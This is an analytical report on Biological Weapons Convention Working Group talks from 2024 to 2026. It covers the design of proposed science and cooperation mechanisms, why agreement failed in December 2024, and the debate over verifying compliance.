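Suppose the Tenth Review Conference meets in late 2027 and adopts the mechanism, and governments want to know whether AI can design the genome (the full set of genetic instructions) of a working virus unlike any known one. The timeline below follows the October 2025 draft, with the changes delegates agreed in August 2026.

| Date | What happens | Where one objection could stop it |
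| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2027 | The Review Conference creates the mechanism, appoints the Committee and chooses a broad theme, such as AI in biology | One state could block any of these decisions under consensus |
| Early 2028 | Governments have 60 days to name their experts to the Review Group | Nowhere; a state that names nobody can send an observer |
| Spring 2028 | The Review Group discusses AI-designed genomes and writes a broad review | One expert could refuse to approve the review |
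| Mid-2028 | The Committee asks for a temporary group of specialists in genome design | One state could reject the group, or later its list of members |
| Autumn 2028 | The temporary group reports and the Committee finishes its own report | One expert in either body could refuse to approve the text |
| End of 2028 | States Parties receive the Committee's report | Nowhere, under the August 2026 text |
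| 2032 | The Eleventh Review Conference receives all the annual reports in one document | One state could block a collective response |

Governments could therefore have advice about a year after choosing the theme. Using a temporary group would probably delay it. States Parties would have to approve the group's creation and then its membership, each time through a written silence procedure like the one for outside donors to the cooperation fund. The group would then need 60 days' notice before meeting, although delegates agreed in February 2026 that its members could shorten this. If the Committee asked for the group in June, its report could easily be delayed until 2029.

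The October timetable also allowed too little time for its first steps. It gave governments 60 days to nominate experts and required the list to be ready 45 days before the Review Group met. Those steps would take at least 105 days, but the group was supposed to meet within 90 days of the Review Conference. Under the wording delegates agreed in August, the group would start work once the 60-day nomination period ends.

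Choosing the Committee's members in the first year is another difficulty. In February, delegates grew more supportive of a plan for the mechanism's chair to draw up a list of members, which the Review Conference would approve as a package. But that conference would also create the mechanism, so there would be no chair to draw up the list beforehand. Guthrie suggested in CBW Events that States Parties would need a one-off arrangement.

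If the question about genomes came up only in 2029, the wording of the Review Conference's theme would matter, because a broader theme could cover more questions. The October draft lets the annual MSP assign specific topics within the theme. The later text, approved by delegates on 21 August 2026, instead refers to additional topics approved by "States Parties", without naming the MSP. A government that disliked the question could presumably still try to keep it off the list until 2032.

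### Annual reports or one every five years

Delegates settled one of the main disputes in August 2026, after a confused start. Under the draft, the Committee would prepare an annual report, and the words "for consideration by the Review Conference" followed in brackets. On 18 August Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets. Russia took this to mean that the words would stay, but South Korea, France and others thought he was deleting them. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* transcript records the argument that followed.

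The United Kingdom said that holding five annual reports until the Review Conference "seriously undermines the value" of the advice. Panama compared the science mechanism with the cooperation mechanism, where nobody expected projects to wait five years for approval. Russia replied that Article XII assigns the review of scientific progress to the Review Conference, which is true, but the article does not prevent governments from reading a report sooner.

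The United States suggested that the Committee report annually to the MSP, but Russia, Cuba and Iran rejected this. Iran wanted the Committee to report to the Review Group, which would then advise the Review Conference. Germany pointed out that the Committee would meet after the Review Group each year, so the group might not be able to consider the report in time. After half an hour without agreement, Meyer put the brackets back.

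Pakistan found a solution with a small group the next day. The Committee will send its report to "States Parties" each year, and in Review Conference years the ISU will compile the reports into one document for the conference. Iran dropped its request to route reporting through the Review Group, according to the United Nations transcript. CBW Events says the annual report will come from the Review Group, but Pakistan told the plenary that it would come from the Committee.

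This was a good compromise because governments will get the advice on time even if a procedural dispute stops the MSP from discussing it. Delegates also deleted the words "upon their request" from the mechanism's main reporting task, so the experts should be able to warn about a development before any government asks.

### Whether the scientists must agree

Under the October draft, each body in the mechanism must adopt its reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". Experts who disagree on the answer must therefore still agree on a text that describes their disagreement. Many of the delegations that called for consensus reports in February accepted this kind of report, which CBW Events calls a "some say this, some say that" report.

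Consensus would give the findings more weight, since a government would find it hard to dismiss a conclusion that its own expert had accepted. But an expert under pressure from their government might refuse to approve an unwelcome finding, and the others might weaken it to get agreement. Recording minority views removes much of the excuse for either. However, the October draft provides no way to proceed if an expert still refuses to approve the report, so a government could in effect veto scientific advice through its nominee.

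Delegates also disagree about how useful a report full of differing views would be. Some want "substantive" reports with recommendations, while others seem to prefer shorter "factual" summaries of the discussion. Guthrie thinks it would be a mistake to set too rigid a format now. He writes in CBW Events that the wording of a question strongly affects the answer, though many diplomats imagine that experts simply answer whatever officials ask. Asking whether AI can design a viral genome, for instance, is different from asking whether it would help an untrained person make a virus. Experts need room to explain this difference even if governments asked only one of the two questions.

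Delegates were able to approve two paragraphs on the Committee's composition because Meyer had set aside the general issue of consensus and they left out the words "by consensus", as the United Nations transcript of 21 August shows. They still have to decide whether to restore those words.

### Who may create a temporary group

Everyone accepts that the mechanism should be able to set up temporary groups. In February, some delegations wanted only the Review Conference to create them, while others wanted the MSP to have that power too. Temporary groups are most useful when something unexpected happens, so waiting for a Review Conference would defeat much of their purpose. The MSP meets every year, but it could not create a group while disputes over its own rules prevented it from working.

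The silence procedure avoids both problems because States Parties can use it at any time. But it still lets one government stop a group, and less openly than a vote in a meeting would. When delegates discussed the same procedure for the cooperation fund in August, some complained that nobody would learn which state had objected. The ISU explained that the Convention gives no direct mandate for silence procedures, although diplomats commonly use them, and that States Parties could add transparency rules.

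On 20 August delegates agreed that temporary groups "may be established for a specific time", and marked the whole paragraph green. The phrase limits how long a group can last but leaves open who creates it. The mechanism would respond faster if the Committee could start a small group itself, within a fixed budget, but governments that worry about losing control of the mechanism would be unlikely to accept this.

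### Choosing a balanced committee

The Reporting Committee would consist of individual experts, so choosing its members is a different task from choosing governments for the Steering Group, as CBW Events noted in August 2025. The October draft allows the experts to come from universities, research institutes, companies and military organizations.

The Committee would have 25 seats for 189 States Parties, so at least 164 would have no national on it. Many delegations therefore want the text to require geographical balance. On 18 August Niger asked for experts "reflecting equitable geographical representation", because the existing phrase, "with due reflection of", required only an effort. Several African and Latin American states supported the change, as did Thailand and Iran. Three days later, Uganda's delegate said that his country "enjoys very rich outbreaks" and that he would be shocked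 if people discussed them without anyone from the countries affected.

The draft also offered two ways to refer to gender. Cuba, South Africa and Panama preferred "gender balance", the usual UN phrase, while Russia and Iran preferred wording about equal opportunities for men and women. The United States wanted to delete all the bracketed language on geography and gender, and did not explain why. Pakistan drafted new wording, but Spain, Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo found it too weak. States had not agreed on the paragraph when the session closed.

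Nobody was proposing a strict regional quota, which could make it harder to find the right specialists, especially in a narrow field such as genome design. A committee of 25 has enough room for both expertise and geographical range, and leaving out whole regions would make its reports easier for governments there to ignore.

Delegates agreed on how to replace a Committee member who leaves early. The Review Conference will approve a list of reserve candidates, up to ten in the August draft. When a seat becomes vacant, the ISU will tell States Parties, who will choose someone from the list at an informal meeting, possibly online to save money. The United States wanted replacements to come from the Review Group, like the original members. Russia said they could be separate experts whom states had proposed for the purpose. The US delegate withdrew its amendment but said the delegation would need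 to look again at the related text, according to the United Nations transcript.

### What to do about conflicts of interest

Governments would nominate the experts, but the experts are supposed to give their own views. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada provisionally accepted in February that all States Parties should pay for Committee members to attend, but said it might reconsider if the members turned out to be government representatives, whose travel it does not normally fund.

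Under the October draft's safeguards, the bodies would meet in closed session, and outside observers would need the chair's permission. Members would have to disclose any conflict of interest to the chair, who would tell the other members and could ask the member concerned to stay out of the discussion. Members and States Parties could also report conflicts that others had failed to disclose. The chair and vice-chairs could suspend or dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct.

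By August 2026 a simpler main paragraph asked members of the Committee and the temporary groups to send the ISU a statement about any activity that might affect their impartiality, or appear to. Germany noted that delegates had removed earlier wording about the consequences of failing to do so. Meyer asked what would happen if a scientist did not declare shares in a biotechnology company, and whether the mechanism should blame the scientist or the government that nominated them.

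Russia wanted to drop the paragraph. It argued that each government was responsible for choosing suitable experts, and that others could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. India shared some of this concern and suggested making the statements voluntary. Panama said that voluntary statements might undermine the mechanism. Poland replied that it had never seen a state misuse the stricter rules of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to question a member's impartiality.

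Other delegations tried to improve the text. France proposed that experts submit their statements before their appointment, and Peru added that experts should keep the statements up to date throughout their term. The United Kingdom suggested letting the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who had given an incomplete statement. These changes would answer most of Meyer's question, because States Parties could consider a known conflict before making an appointment and the chair could act on a hidden one.

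Canada and the United States stressed that a declared conflict of interest need not disqualify anyone. The people who know most about designing genomes may well work for companies that sell the technology. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, writes in CBW Events that experts take declarations seriously because they could lose their reputation and future funding over a false one. That risk probably deters academics more than officials whose governments want a particular answer. Delegates had not agreed on the paragraph by the end of the August session.

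### Whether the mandate would lapse

How the mandate ends could matter more to the mechanism's survival than any other choice. The October draft makes the mandate "subject to renewal" at the next Review Conference, which would let one state end the mechanism by refusing to agree. In February some delegations preferred the mandate to continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, in which case one state could keep the mechanism going by blocking that decision.

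On 18 August 2026 delegates considered a paragraph under which the Review Conference would review the mechanism and "decide on the renewal of its mandate". Russia wanted to add "by consensus". According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom called the addition superfluous because the Review Conference would follow its own rules of procedure. However, those rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, which Russia's addition would rule out even if nearly every State Party wanted to keep the mechanism.

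Russia first said it would accept the agreed part of this paragraph only when others accepted a passage on verification, which the United States was not ready to do. Russia gave way that afternoon, and delegates approved everything except the words "by consensus". The text therefore favours renewal at each Review Conference, although, according to the United Nations transcript, Meyer said two days later that he had "no doubt" delegations would reopen green text in December.

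The ISU also has to be renewed at each Review Conference, and it always has been. But the ISU organizes meetings and collects forms, which governments rarely object to. A scientific committee that does its job well will eventually publish something a government dislikes.

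## Why did the two mechanisms fail to win agreement in December 2024?

At the Fifth Session, from 2 to 13 December 2024, the Chair, Frederico Meyer, tried to win approval for both mechanisms well before the Group finished its other work. Russia stopped the attempt on the second-to-last evening by arguing that the Group's mandate did not allow it. The attempt might have failed even without Russia's objection, because several paragraphs were still in dispute and Iran also wanted to settle every topic together.

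### The case for an early decision

In August 2024, Italy had called for an early decision. Its delegation warned that States Parties might end up with nothing if they held back each agreement until all the others were ready (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2024). Italy wanted a Special Conference in 2025 to approve both mechanisms while the Group continued work on its other topics.

Meyer took up this plan and added to it. At a retreat for delegates that France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom organized in Montreux on 21 and 22 November, he proposed that the mechanisms start work provisionally, according to UNODA's yearbook. Until the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, both would focus on helping the Group with compliance and verification.

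Verification lagged behind the other topics, which was a good reason not to wait for it. Guthrie (2024) noted clear signs during the session that the Group could not agree on a full package until its ideas on verification were better developed. The verification talks also needed scientific help, because States Parties had not studied the technical side since the VEREX experts reported in 1993. A provisional start would have let governments try out both mechanisms before correcting their terms in 2027.

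Meyer also wanted a result in 2025, the anniversary year in which the Review Conference had hoped the Group would finish. He told delegates on the first day that they needed a "forcing mechanism" to end the Convention's deadlock, but cautioned them against calling a Special Conference without substantial recommendations.

### What the Chair proposed

Meyer's revised draft, dated Sunday 8 December, contained a decision on each mechanism, with terms of reference for the bodies involved and for the cooperation fund. Later drafts have kept much of the basic design. *Discussion of the S&T mechanism and ongoing bilateral consultations* (Guthrie, 2024) describes a science mechanism with the open group and smaller committee that appear in later drafts. The cooperation mechanism already had its Steering Group.

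The main differences from the BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025 are in timing and status:

| | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the other topics | States Parties would establish the mechanisms first | The mechanisms are annexes to one report on all topics |
| Who would establish them | A Special Conference in 2025 | The conference that receives the full report, probably the Tenth Review Conference |
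| Status | Provisional until 2027 | A regular mandate, which Review Conferences could renew |
| Work of the science mechanism | Only advice to the Group on compliance and verification | Annual reviews and advice on a wide range of subjects |

According to UNODA, the December draft required only the science mechanism to concentrate on verification. Meyer may have dropped the idea of giving the cooperation mechanism the same focus, and it was never obvious what a body that pays for laboratory training would add to a debate about inspections. The restriction on the science mechanism would have made governments wait until at least 2027 for its advice on anything else.

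### The session from 2 to 12 December

The session met in a temporary building at the Palais des Nations that had few places for delegates to talk discreetly. CBW Events considered this a real drawback because small groups of delegates had often solved problems through such talks at earlier meetings.

On Monday 2 December, delegates were scheduled to discuss assistance after an attack, but Russia first questioned the role of intergovernmental organizations. It accepted six organizations as observers but would not let the EU submit its views as official documents, pointing out that the EU's last ones had criticized Russia. After the plenary, delegates discussed the cooperation mechanism informally.

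On Tuesday delegates discussed confidence-building, then held informal talks on the science mechanism. Russia presented its proposal for declarations of military biomedical work abroad, and its references to Ukraine provoked points of order. Delegates debated verification on Wednesday and Thursday, and also held an informal session on Meyer's proposal on Thursday. On Friday 6 December the Friends of the Chair for institutional matters presented provisional estimates of what the mechanisms would cost. The estimates did not include the cost of the extra staff the ISU would need.

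Meyer introduced the revised draft in plenary on Monday 9 December and told delegates that the time for restating positions was over. Most speakers supported the cooperation mechanism and wanted it soon, but many delegations were still waiting for instructions from their capitals. Some worried about the cost-sharing and arrears rules, and some asked for a fair and transparent way of choosing the Steering Group. Iran again raised the issues of sanctions and export licence refusals, and Russia supported it on sanctions. The afternoon meeting broke off early, apparently so that Meyer could ask delegations individually what they could not accept.

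Delegates discussed the science mechanism in plenary for little more than an hour on Tuesday 10 December. They generally thought it the better developed of the two mechanisms, but wanted more assurance that the expert committee would be balanced and independent. Many were optimistic about adopting both mechanisms promptly, but Iran was not, and told the meeting, "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed."

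On Wednesday 11 December, Vice-Chair Irakli Jgenti chaired another debate on verification while Meyer negotiated elsewhere. Meyer circulated a new version that afternoon, heard reactions and announced that a small group would continue the next morning. He did not say publicly who would be in it.

The small group met on Thursday in place of the morning plenary. At a short afternoon plenary, delegates received three replacement paragraphs, but other paragraphs from Wednesday's draft were still under negotiation. They expected to work late into the night.

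### Russia's objection

The consultations stopped abruptly that evening. UNODA attributes this to "one State party" that objected to holding a Special Conference before the Group had completed all its work. The next day, Guthrie (2024), in *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations*, named the state as Russia, though he warned that details were sketchy because the meeting had been private. An article republished by Portside also says Russia blocked consensus.

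Russia based its objection on paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions, which deals with the Group's final report. It argued that this paragraph also governs paragraphs 18 and 19, on the two mechanisms. On this reading, States Parties could not establish either mechanism until the Group had finished with all seven topics.

This reading is possible, since paragraph 16 names the Special Conference as a recipient of the completed report. But paragraphs 18 and 19 do not require the Group to wait for that report. The timetable, which States Parties adopted by consensus in March 2023, also counts against Russia's reading. CBW Events points out that the timetable set aside days specifically for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that governments expected to settle the basic details by then.

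### The last day

On the morning of Friday 13 December, Meyer gave a speech that Guthrie, writing in CBW Events, called the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. Meyer said that nobody had anticipated Russia's interpretation and that developing countries would suffer most from the delay. He warned that the mechanisms would "at best" be "born old" if they had to wait for every other item on the agenda. He ended by apologising for having thought that the devil was only in the details, when it had got into the room.

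Nearly 40 speakers followed. UNODA says all of them supported Meyer's proposal, while CBW Events reports many statements of regret and some frustration that the objection came so late. Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, disagreed with Russia's interpretation of the text. Guthrie (2024) recorded him arguing in August that the mechanisms had a special place in the final document because each had its own paragraph.

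Belgium then asked for the objecting state to be named or to repeat its objection, since many delegations had not been in the small group. By custom, delegates do not say in plenary which state objected in informal consultations. Nobody answered, and Meyer closed the session without a procedural report. Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate before the gavel came down, which would mean that it lost its chance to explain itself to the full meeting.

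Russia did not mention the dispute at its next opportunity, the *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2024), issued three days later. In it, Vorontsov said that Russia shared the majority's strong interest in cooperation and listed a scientific advisory committee among Russia's own proposals.

Supporters of an early decision replied in more detail in a working paper for that month's MSP, setting out their own interpretation of the mandate. The paper had 39 sponsors, according to CBW Events. Most were European countries or other US allies, with Samoa and Timor-Leste among the exceptions, so the list of sponsors does not show how many developing countries would have challenged Russia openly.

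### How well the explanations fit

*Derailment of the Fifth Working Group* (2025), an article by the Council on Strategic Risks, a US security institute, blames a single state for undermining the year's progress on the final evening. There is good evidence for this. Meyer had been promoting his plan for three weeks before Russia raised its reading of paragraph 16. Guthrie noted that none of Russia's usual allies, including its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, publicly endorsed its action. Russia's objection also fits its record of holding up meetings on procedural grounds.

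But Iran also wanted to wait, and had openly taken much the same position as Russia two days earlier. Before the session, Guthrie (2024), in *The closure of the Fourth Session and preparations for the Fifth*, had described some delegations as "maximalist" because they would adopt nothing until every issue was settled. Even if Russia had kept quiet on Thursday, Iran could have blocked the proposal on Friday. It might also have given way, since delegations often state a firm position in debate and accept less at the end.

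Russia may have feared that governments would lose interest in a binding verification treaty once they had the mechanisms. In October 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said that work on a binding protocol should resume "first and foremost", and Vorontsov again called for a protocol in his December statement. This fear would be rational for a state that wants a treaty, because letting others have the popular measures first would reduce its bargaining power. Iran had made a similar argument in 2016.

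The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, however, because there is no public record of Russia giving it as a reason. The proposal would also have given supporters of verification a scientific body working only on verification for two years. Guthrie compared the mechanisms to a car's engine, which States Parties could have tested before assembling the rest of the car.

Gaps in the text also hindered agreement. Guthrie had judged the cooperation mechanism much less developed than the science mechanism, and because the two were politically linked, either could hold up the other. In August 2025 delegates accepted many elements of Meyer's proposal, but Guthrie (2025) found no clear shared idea of what would make a cooperation mechanism effective. A year later, delegates were still arguing about sanctions and outside donors.

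The proposal could therefore have failed on Friday even if no one had disputed the mandate. But a provisional text did not have to settle everything, and unfinished drafting does not explain why the talks stopped on Thursday evening, with a night and a day left.

Delegates were short of time. They received the revised draft only five days before the session closed and had to fit the negotiations around scheduled debates on other topics. More time might have helped with the Steering Group or the arrears rule. Lack of time explains Russia's objection less well, because Italy's proposal for a Special Conference dated from August and Russia did not need to study the new draft to decide that the mandate ruled one out. If Russia had raised its objection on 2 December, delegates could have spent the session looking for a way round it, perhaps by agreeing on the terms of reference and leaving the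 starting date open.

### What happened next

A Special Conference remained possible in theory. On 13 December the United Kingdom, also speaking for the United States, confirmed that the depositaries would convene one if a majority of States Parties asked. France had prepared a declaration for governments to sign, and would have needed 94 signatures because the Convention had 187 States Parties at the end of 2024.

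Even with them, the conference would also have needed consensus, and Russia could have objected again. Many governments were also reluctant to call a conference unless they were confident of the result. It did not take place, and the mechanisms were not in place by either anniversary.

The Meeting of States Parties on 16–18 December could not rescue the plan because it barely met. The *Draft report of the 2024 Meeting of States Parties* (2024) records that none of the three regional groups nominated a Chair. Two had declined before the Working Group's talks collapsed, so the collapse was not the main cause of the lack of nominations. Delegates appointed Yuri Sterk of Bulgaria solely to help them produce and adopt a report.

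The states parties agreed on the dates of the 2025 meetings, which the UN needed before it could book rooms, and finished on the first afternoon. According to UNODA, they could not adopt an agenda, a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they did not discuss the budget or the ISU's annual report. Governments had paid for three days, but Guthrie calculated that the meeting used about 25 minutes of plenary time.

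The Working Group had no session until August 2025. Meyer's term as Chair ended in December, and nobody had volunteered to replace him. States Parties eventually agreed that he and the two Vice-Chairs should stay on for 2025.

Meyer changed his approach that year, and by October he had combined the mechanisms and the seven topics in one draft report. CBW Events reported that many delegations had complained in August about how long the mechanisms were taking. But the single report gave Russia and Iran the sequence they had wanted and, in practice, moved the earliest likely start for either mechanism from 2025 to 2027.

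## What has the Working Group agreed about verifying compliance?

The Working Group has not agreed on a way to verify compliance. Its main result is broad support for handing the question to a successor, the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG). That support was still provisional when the Tenth Session opened on 7 December 2026. Governments disagree about whether the OEWG's measures must be legally binding and which articles they should cover. An older doubt about whether anyone can verify a ban on biological weapons at all underlies both disputes.

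### Why biological weapons are hard to verify

A vaccine manufacturer and a weapons programme may both have fermenters, freeze-dryers, high-containment rooms and live anthrax bacteria. Inspectors who find these learn very little unless they also know what the equipment and bacteria are for.

Counting stocks helps little, because a bacterium that divides every half-hour can have more than a billion descendants after 15 hours. A state could destroy its stocks before a visit and regrow them from a single vial. Large quantities can still be revealing. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s became suspicious partly because the country had imported far more growth medium, which feeds bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme.

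There are also too many sites for any inspectorate to visit them all regularly. CBW Events points out that it is misleading to think of a single "biotechnology industry", because so many industries now use biological methods. Governments would therefore have to decide which sites matter.

Many of these sites hold commercial secrets, and sampling is a particular worry. A sample from a chemical plant reveals what the plant makes, but anyone who takes away a sample of a company's production strain could grow the organism that makes its product. Military laboratories that develop vaccines and detectors raise a different concern, because their records may show which diseases a country cannot yet defend against.

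### What each method could show

"Verification" can refer to anything from reading scientific journals to searching a suspected weapons site. The main methods have different blind spots:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | What a state admits to having, which others can compare with later evidence | Anything the state leaves out |
| Open-source analysis of publications, trade data and satellite images | Purchases, construction or research that do not fit the declarations | Secret work, and small laboratories that look ordinary from outside |
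| Routine visits | Whether equipment, staff and records fit the declared work | Undeclared sites, and work that the host stopped before the visit |
| Sampling | Whether a particular organism or toxin is present, sometimes even after cleaning | Why it is there |
| Investigations after an accusation or a suspicious outbreak | Detailed evidence about one case | Cases nobody has noticed, or where the accused state refuses access |

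Suppose a state declares a plant that makes an injectable anthrax vaccine for cattle. Trade records show that the plant has bought machinery for turning cultures into fine powder, which an injectable vaccine does not need. Visiting inspectors ask what the machinery is for, and the staff say they also make a powdered pesticide from a related, harmless bacterium. The inspectors can check this against sales records and take samples from the machine. Finding the harmless bacterium would support the staff's explanation, but if the samples contain anthrax, the state would have to explain why it was in the machine.

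None of these steps would be enough without the others. Throughout, inspectors would test a stated purpose, as the general purpose criterion requires. CBW Events reports that analysts widely regard this criterion as the key to verifying the Convention's prohibitions.

The VEREX experts came to a similar view about combining methods in the early 1990s. A working paper from the 1994 BWC Special Conference recalled that every measure they studied had both capabilities and limitations, and that some combinations of on-site and off-site measures could provide useful information. According to VEREX (1993), the experts first listed possible measures without judging their usefulness, then sorted them into on-site and off-site measures in seven broad categories. They examined the measures in late 1992, evaluated them in mid-1993 and wrote their report that September. CBW Events gives the final number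 of measures as 21 and quotes the experts' conclusion that some would help to strengthen the Convention.

### Whether verification could be effective

Combining verification methods can greatly reduce the number of innocent sites under suspicion. For example, if ten of 10,000 declared sites hid weapons work, and a visit aroused suspicion at 80 per cent of the guilty sites and 2 per cent of the innocent ones, inspectors would suspect eight guilty sites and about 200 innocent ones. Only about one suspect in 26 would be guilty. If inspectors then checked all the suspects with a second, independent method that was equally accurate, about six guilty sites and four innocent ones would remain under suspicion.

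These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real error rates. The second method may also be less independent than it looks, because a cover story that satisfies a visitor may satisfy an auditor too. In this example, inspectors miss about four of the ten sites in violation, and they never see undeclared sites.

Sceptics conclude that verification would burden honest laboratories and fail to catch a careful violator. That was much of the American case against the protocol in 2001. Sceptics also worry about false reassurance, because a government could pass inspections and cite them in its defence while continuing prohibited work elsewhere.

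Supporters reply that a system does not have to catch every violation to be useful. A state that must keep a programme out of its declarations, hide its purchases and prepare its staff for interviews will find the programme slower and riskier. Verification could also help an innocent state answer accusations. In 2022 the United States and Ukraine could answer Russia's accusations only with their own statements and presentations, because no independent body had visited the laboratories.

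The supporters' case is strongest for known laboratories, where inspectors could at least compare what they saw with what they had been told. It is weaker for a small secret programme, which intelligence agencies or defectors are more likely to discover. A government that makes accusations in bad faith will probably not withdraw them because of an inspection report, though the report might make it easier for other governments to take sides. A UNIDIR primer (2023) lists activities that "could be indicative of" compliance or non-compliance. That cautious wording seems about right, because verification would produce evidence for governments to weigh but only occasionally proof.

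### Practice visits

Trials could replace some of these guesses with data. The Working Group's October 2025 draft encourages States Parties to organize or join trials of possible measures, working closely with the industries concerned, and to send their findings to the OEWG. Taking part would be voluntary, and the draft does not set out a common method.

Governments could draw on the practice inspections that several of them held during the protocol talks of the 1990s. But laboratories have changed a great deal since then, and inspectors today would have to deal with work that people design on computers and order from outside suppliers.

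Trial inspections of honest laboratories can show how long an inspection takes, what it costs the host and how often inspectors raise false alarms, but not how often they would miss a violation. To measure that, some hosts would have to hide something by arrangement with the organizers, and the inspectors could not know which hosts had done so. Companies may be reluctant to volunteer for this, so government laboratories would probably have to go first.

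### Why the Group proposed another group

By February 2026 there was "a clear consensus", according to CBW Events, that the Tenth Review Conference should establish the OEWG. Delegates first debated verification over three days in December 2023 (BWPP, *Working Group discussions on compliance and verification*, 2023). They returned to it on three days in December 2024 (CBW Events, *Plenary discussions of compliance and verification plus a new proposal draft*, 2024) and on two more in August 2025.

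The Review Conference asked the Working Group to develop measures, and after four years the Group is proposing another group to develop them. But the Group's timetable included only ten days on verification, while the last three VEREX sessions took six weeks to deal with the technical questions alone. Littlewood and Lentzos also wrote in 2024 that governments needed time to see the difference between verification as an abstract idea and as a practical problem.

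Governments can also agree to the proposal without giving up their positions on a binding treaty, since supporters can regard the OEWG as the place to negotiate one and opponents can expect to block it there.

### What the OEWG would do

The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025, which delegates have since amended, contains the fullest public description of the OEWG's mandate. That description begins by recognizing that disarmament agreements should provide for adequate verification "satisfactory to all parties concerned", wording that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1978. This goes further than the 2022 mandate, which only listed verification as a topic.

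The OEWG would "develop with a view to establishing" concrete measures to build confidence in compliance and to detect and deter violations. The 2022 Review Conference used the same phrase for the cooperation and science mechanisms, and neither exists four years later.

**Declarations.** The OEWG would consider the purpose and scope of mandatory declarations and how to harmonize them with the existing confidence-building measures, which could complement verification but not replace it. It is difficult to decide what a state must declare. A rule that covered only maximum-containment laboratories and large vaccine plants would keep the number of sites manageable but leave out many places where a state could hide a small programme. Extending the rule to every laboratory with a fermenter would produce too many declarations to review.

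**Methods.** The OEWG would consider both on-site and off-site approaches, provided they were practicable, proportionate and cost-effective. Like VEREX, it would look at how measures complement one another. It would also look at how new science, such as artificial intelligence, might improve them or make others possible.

The OEWG would examine how to investigate allegations "rapidly and credibly". The draft does not specify who could start or stop an investigation. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers one model, in which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. That is a much lower barrier than getting a resolution past the Security Council's vetoes. But no member requested a challenge inspection in that treaty's first 25 years, so a strong power to investigate may go unused if governments think using it is too provocative.

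Investigations would have to balance effective verification with protecting national security information and company secrets. The chemical treaty does this partly through managed access, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment, remove papers unrelated to the inspection or restrict what inspectors test for in a sample. The host must then make reasonable efforts to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Something similar could work for biology, perhaps with the analysis done inside the plant so that no living sample leaves it. However, a state could also use any of these restrictions to hide a violation.

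Another passage of the draft, more worrying for supporters of verification, would have the OEWG develop its measures "without prejudice to" states' national security, intellectual property and economic interests. Read strictly, this wording would rule out most inspections. It would give any government that disliked a proposal a respectable reason to object, much as the "negative impacts" condition in the 2022 mandate does.

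**Institutions and staff.** The OEWG would study what organization, money and technical support verification would require, including the option of a new agency. It would also consider how to train experts in every region, so that States Parties had a pool of inspectors ready. This is partly a matter of fairness, as governments would find it hard to accept findings from inspectors who all came from a few wealthy countries.

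Under the draft, the OEWG would meet for 20 days a year, though that figure was still in brackets (not yet agreed) in October 2025, and the years were left blank. If it met from 2028 to 2031, it would have 80 days, compared with 60 for the Working Group's whole programme. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless States Parties called a Special Conference sooner. Any treaty would then need to be signed and ratified, so binding inspections would be unlikely to begin before the mid-2030s.

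The October draft would apply the Review Conference's rules of procedure to the OEWG and require consensus for its final report. Unlike the 2022 mandate, it does not require consensus for all of the group's work. In principle, the OEWG could vote on a disputed point during its work, though one state could still block the final report. Meyer has kept the wider question of consensus separate from the rest of the talks since August 2026, so these rules may well change.

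### Whether only binding measures count

The October draft repeats the phrase "including possible legally-binding measures" from 2022. When delegates discussed it in February 2026, some repeated their 2022 position that a verification system must be legally binding to be effective. They argue that the states that most need checking are the least likely to volunteer, and that a government that admits inspectors voluntarily can stop at any time.

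Others replied that a system would need a binding core but could have voluntary measures around it, according to CBW Events. A state can start sharing laboratory methods or inviting visitors next year, without a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a protocol that the United States or Russia stayed out of would leave a very large gap.

The second position has more merit because inspectors need a legal right to insist on entering a suspected site, but nobody needs a treaty to analyse trade data. Still, supporters of a treaty reasonably fear that governments would adopt the voluntary parts and never return to the rest.

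After several amendments in February, Meyer asked Bastiaan Blaauw of the Netherlands to consult delegations in the room. Blaauw concluded that the Chair's original wording was the best basis for further work. In August the United States again raised questions about the term "legally-binding". The term has stayed in the text because it commits no state to anything, but the OEWG could not long avoid deciding whether measures should be legally binding. Littlewood and Lentzos warned in 2024 that if a few states would accept only a single binding instrument, or a few others would accept no binding measure, the impasse would probably prevent any consensus report.

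### Which articles verification should cover

In February the United States proposed that the OEWG concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. This would keep its task small and focused on the danger most people have in mind.

Many delegations objected, for two different reasons. Some wanted verification to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which, according to CBW Events, is a way of including Article X on peaceful cooperation. They see the Convention as a bargain and do not want inspectors to check only half of it. But inspectors would have no standard for judging whether a state had cooperated enough, so verifying Article X would probably become a review of export refusals.

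Other delegations made the better objection that Articles I and II are not the only ones that forbid something. Article III, for example, bans helping anyone else to acquire biological weapons. A state could pay for another country's weapons programme without holding any weapons itself, and under a narrow reading of the American proposal, verification might not cover this.

The October draft would have suited both sides. It calls for measures "clearly tied to specific obligations", which favours a narrow scope, but also for evidence of compliance with "the provisions of the Convention", which could mean every provision. Delegates did not agree on the paragraph in February.

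### Whether to resume the 1994 mandate

Some governments would prefer to return to the Ad Hoc Group, whose 1994 mandate to draft a legally binding instrument is still formally in force. They would not have to set up a new group or argue again about whether to draft such an instrument, and they could draw on the years of detailed work its negotiators left behind.

Opponents reply that the science is 30 years out of date and that the old mandate points towards a single treaty, which is what they dispute. Consensus would still be needed if the mandate were revived, and a government that rejects a binding protocol in the OEWG would also reject it in the Ad Hoc Group.

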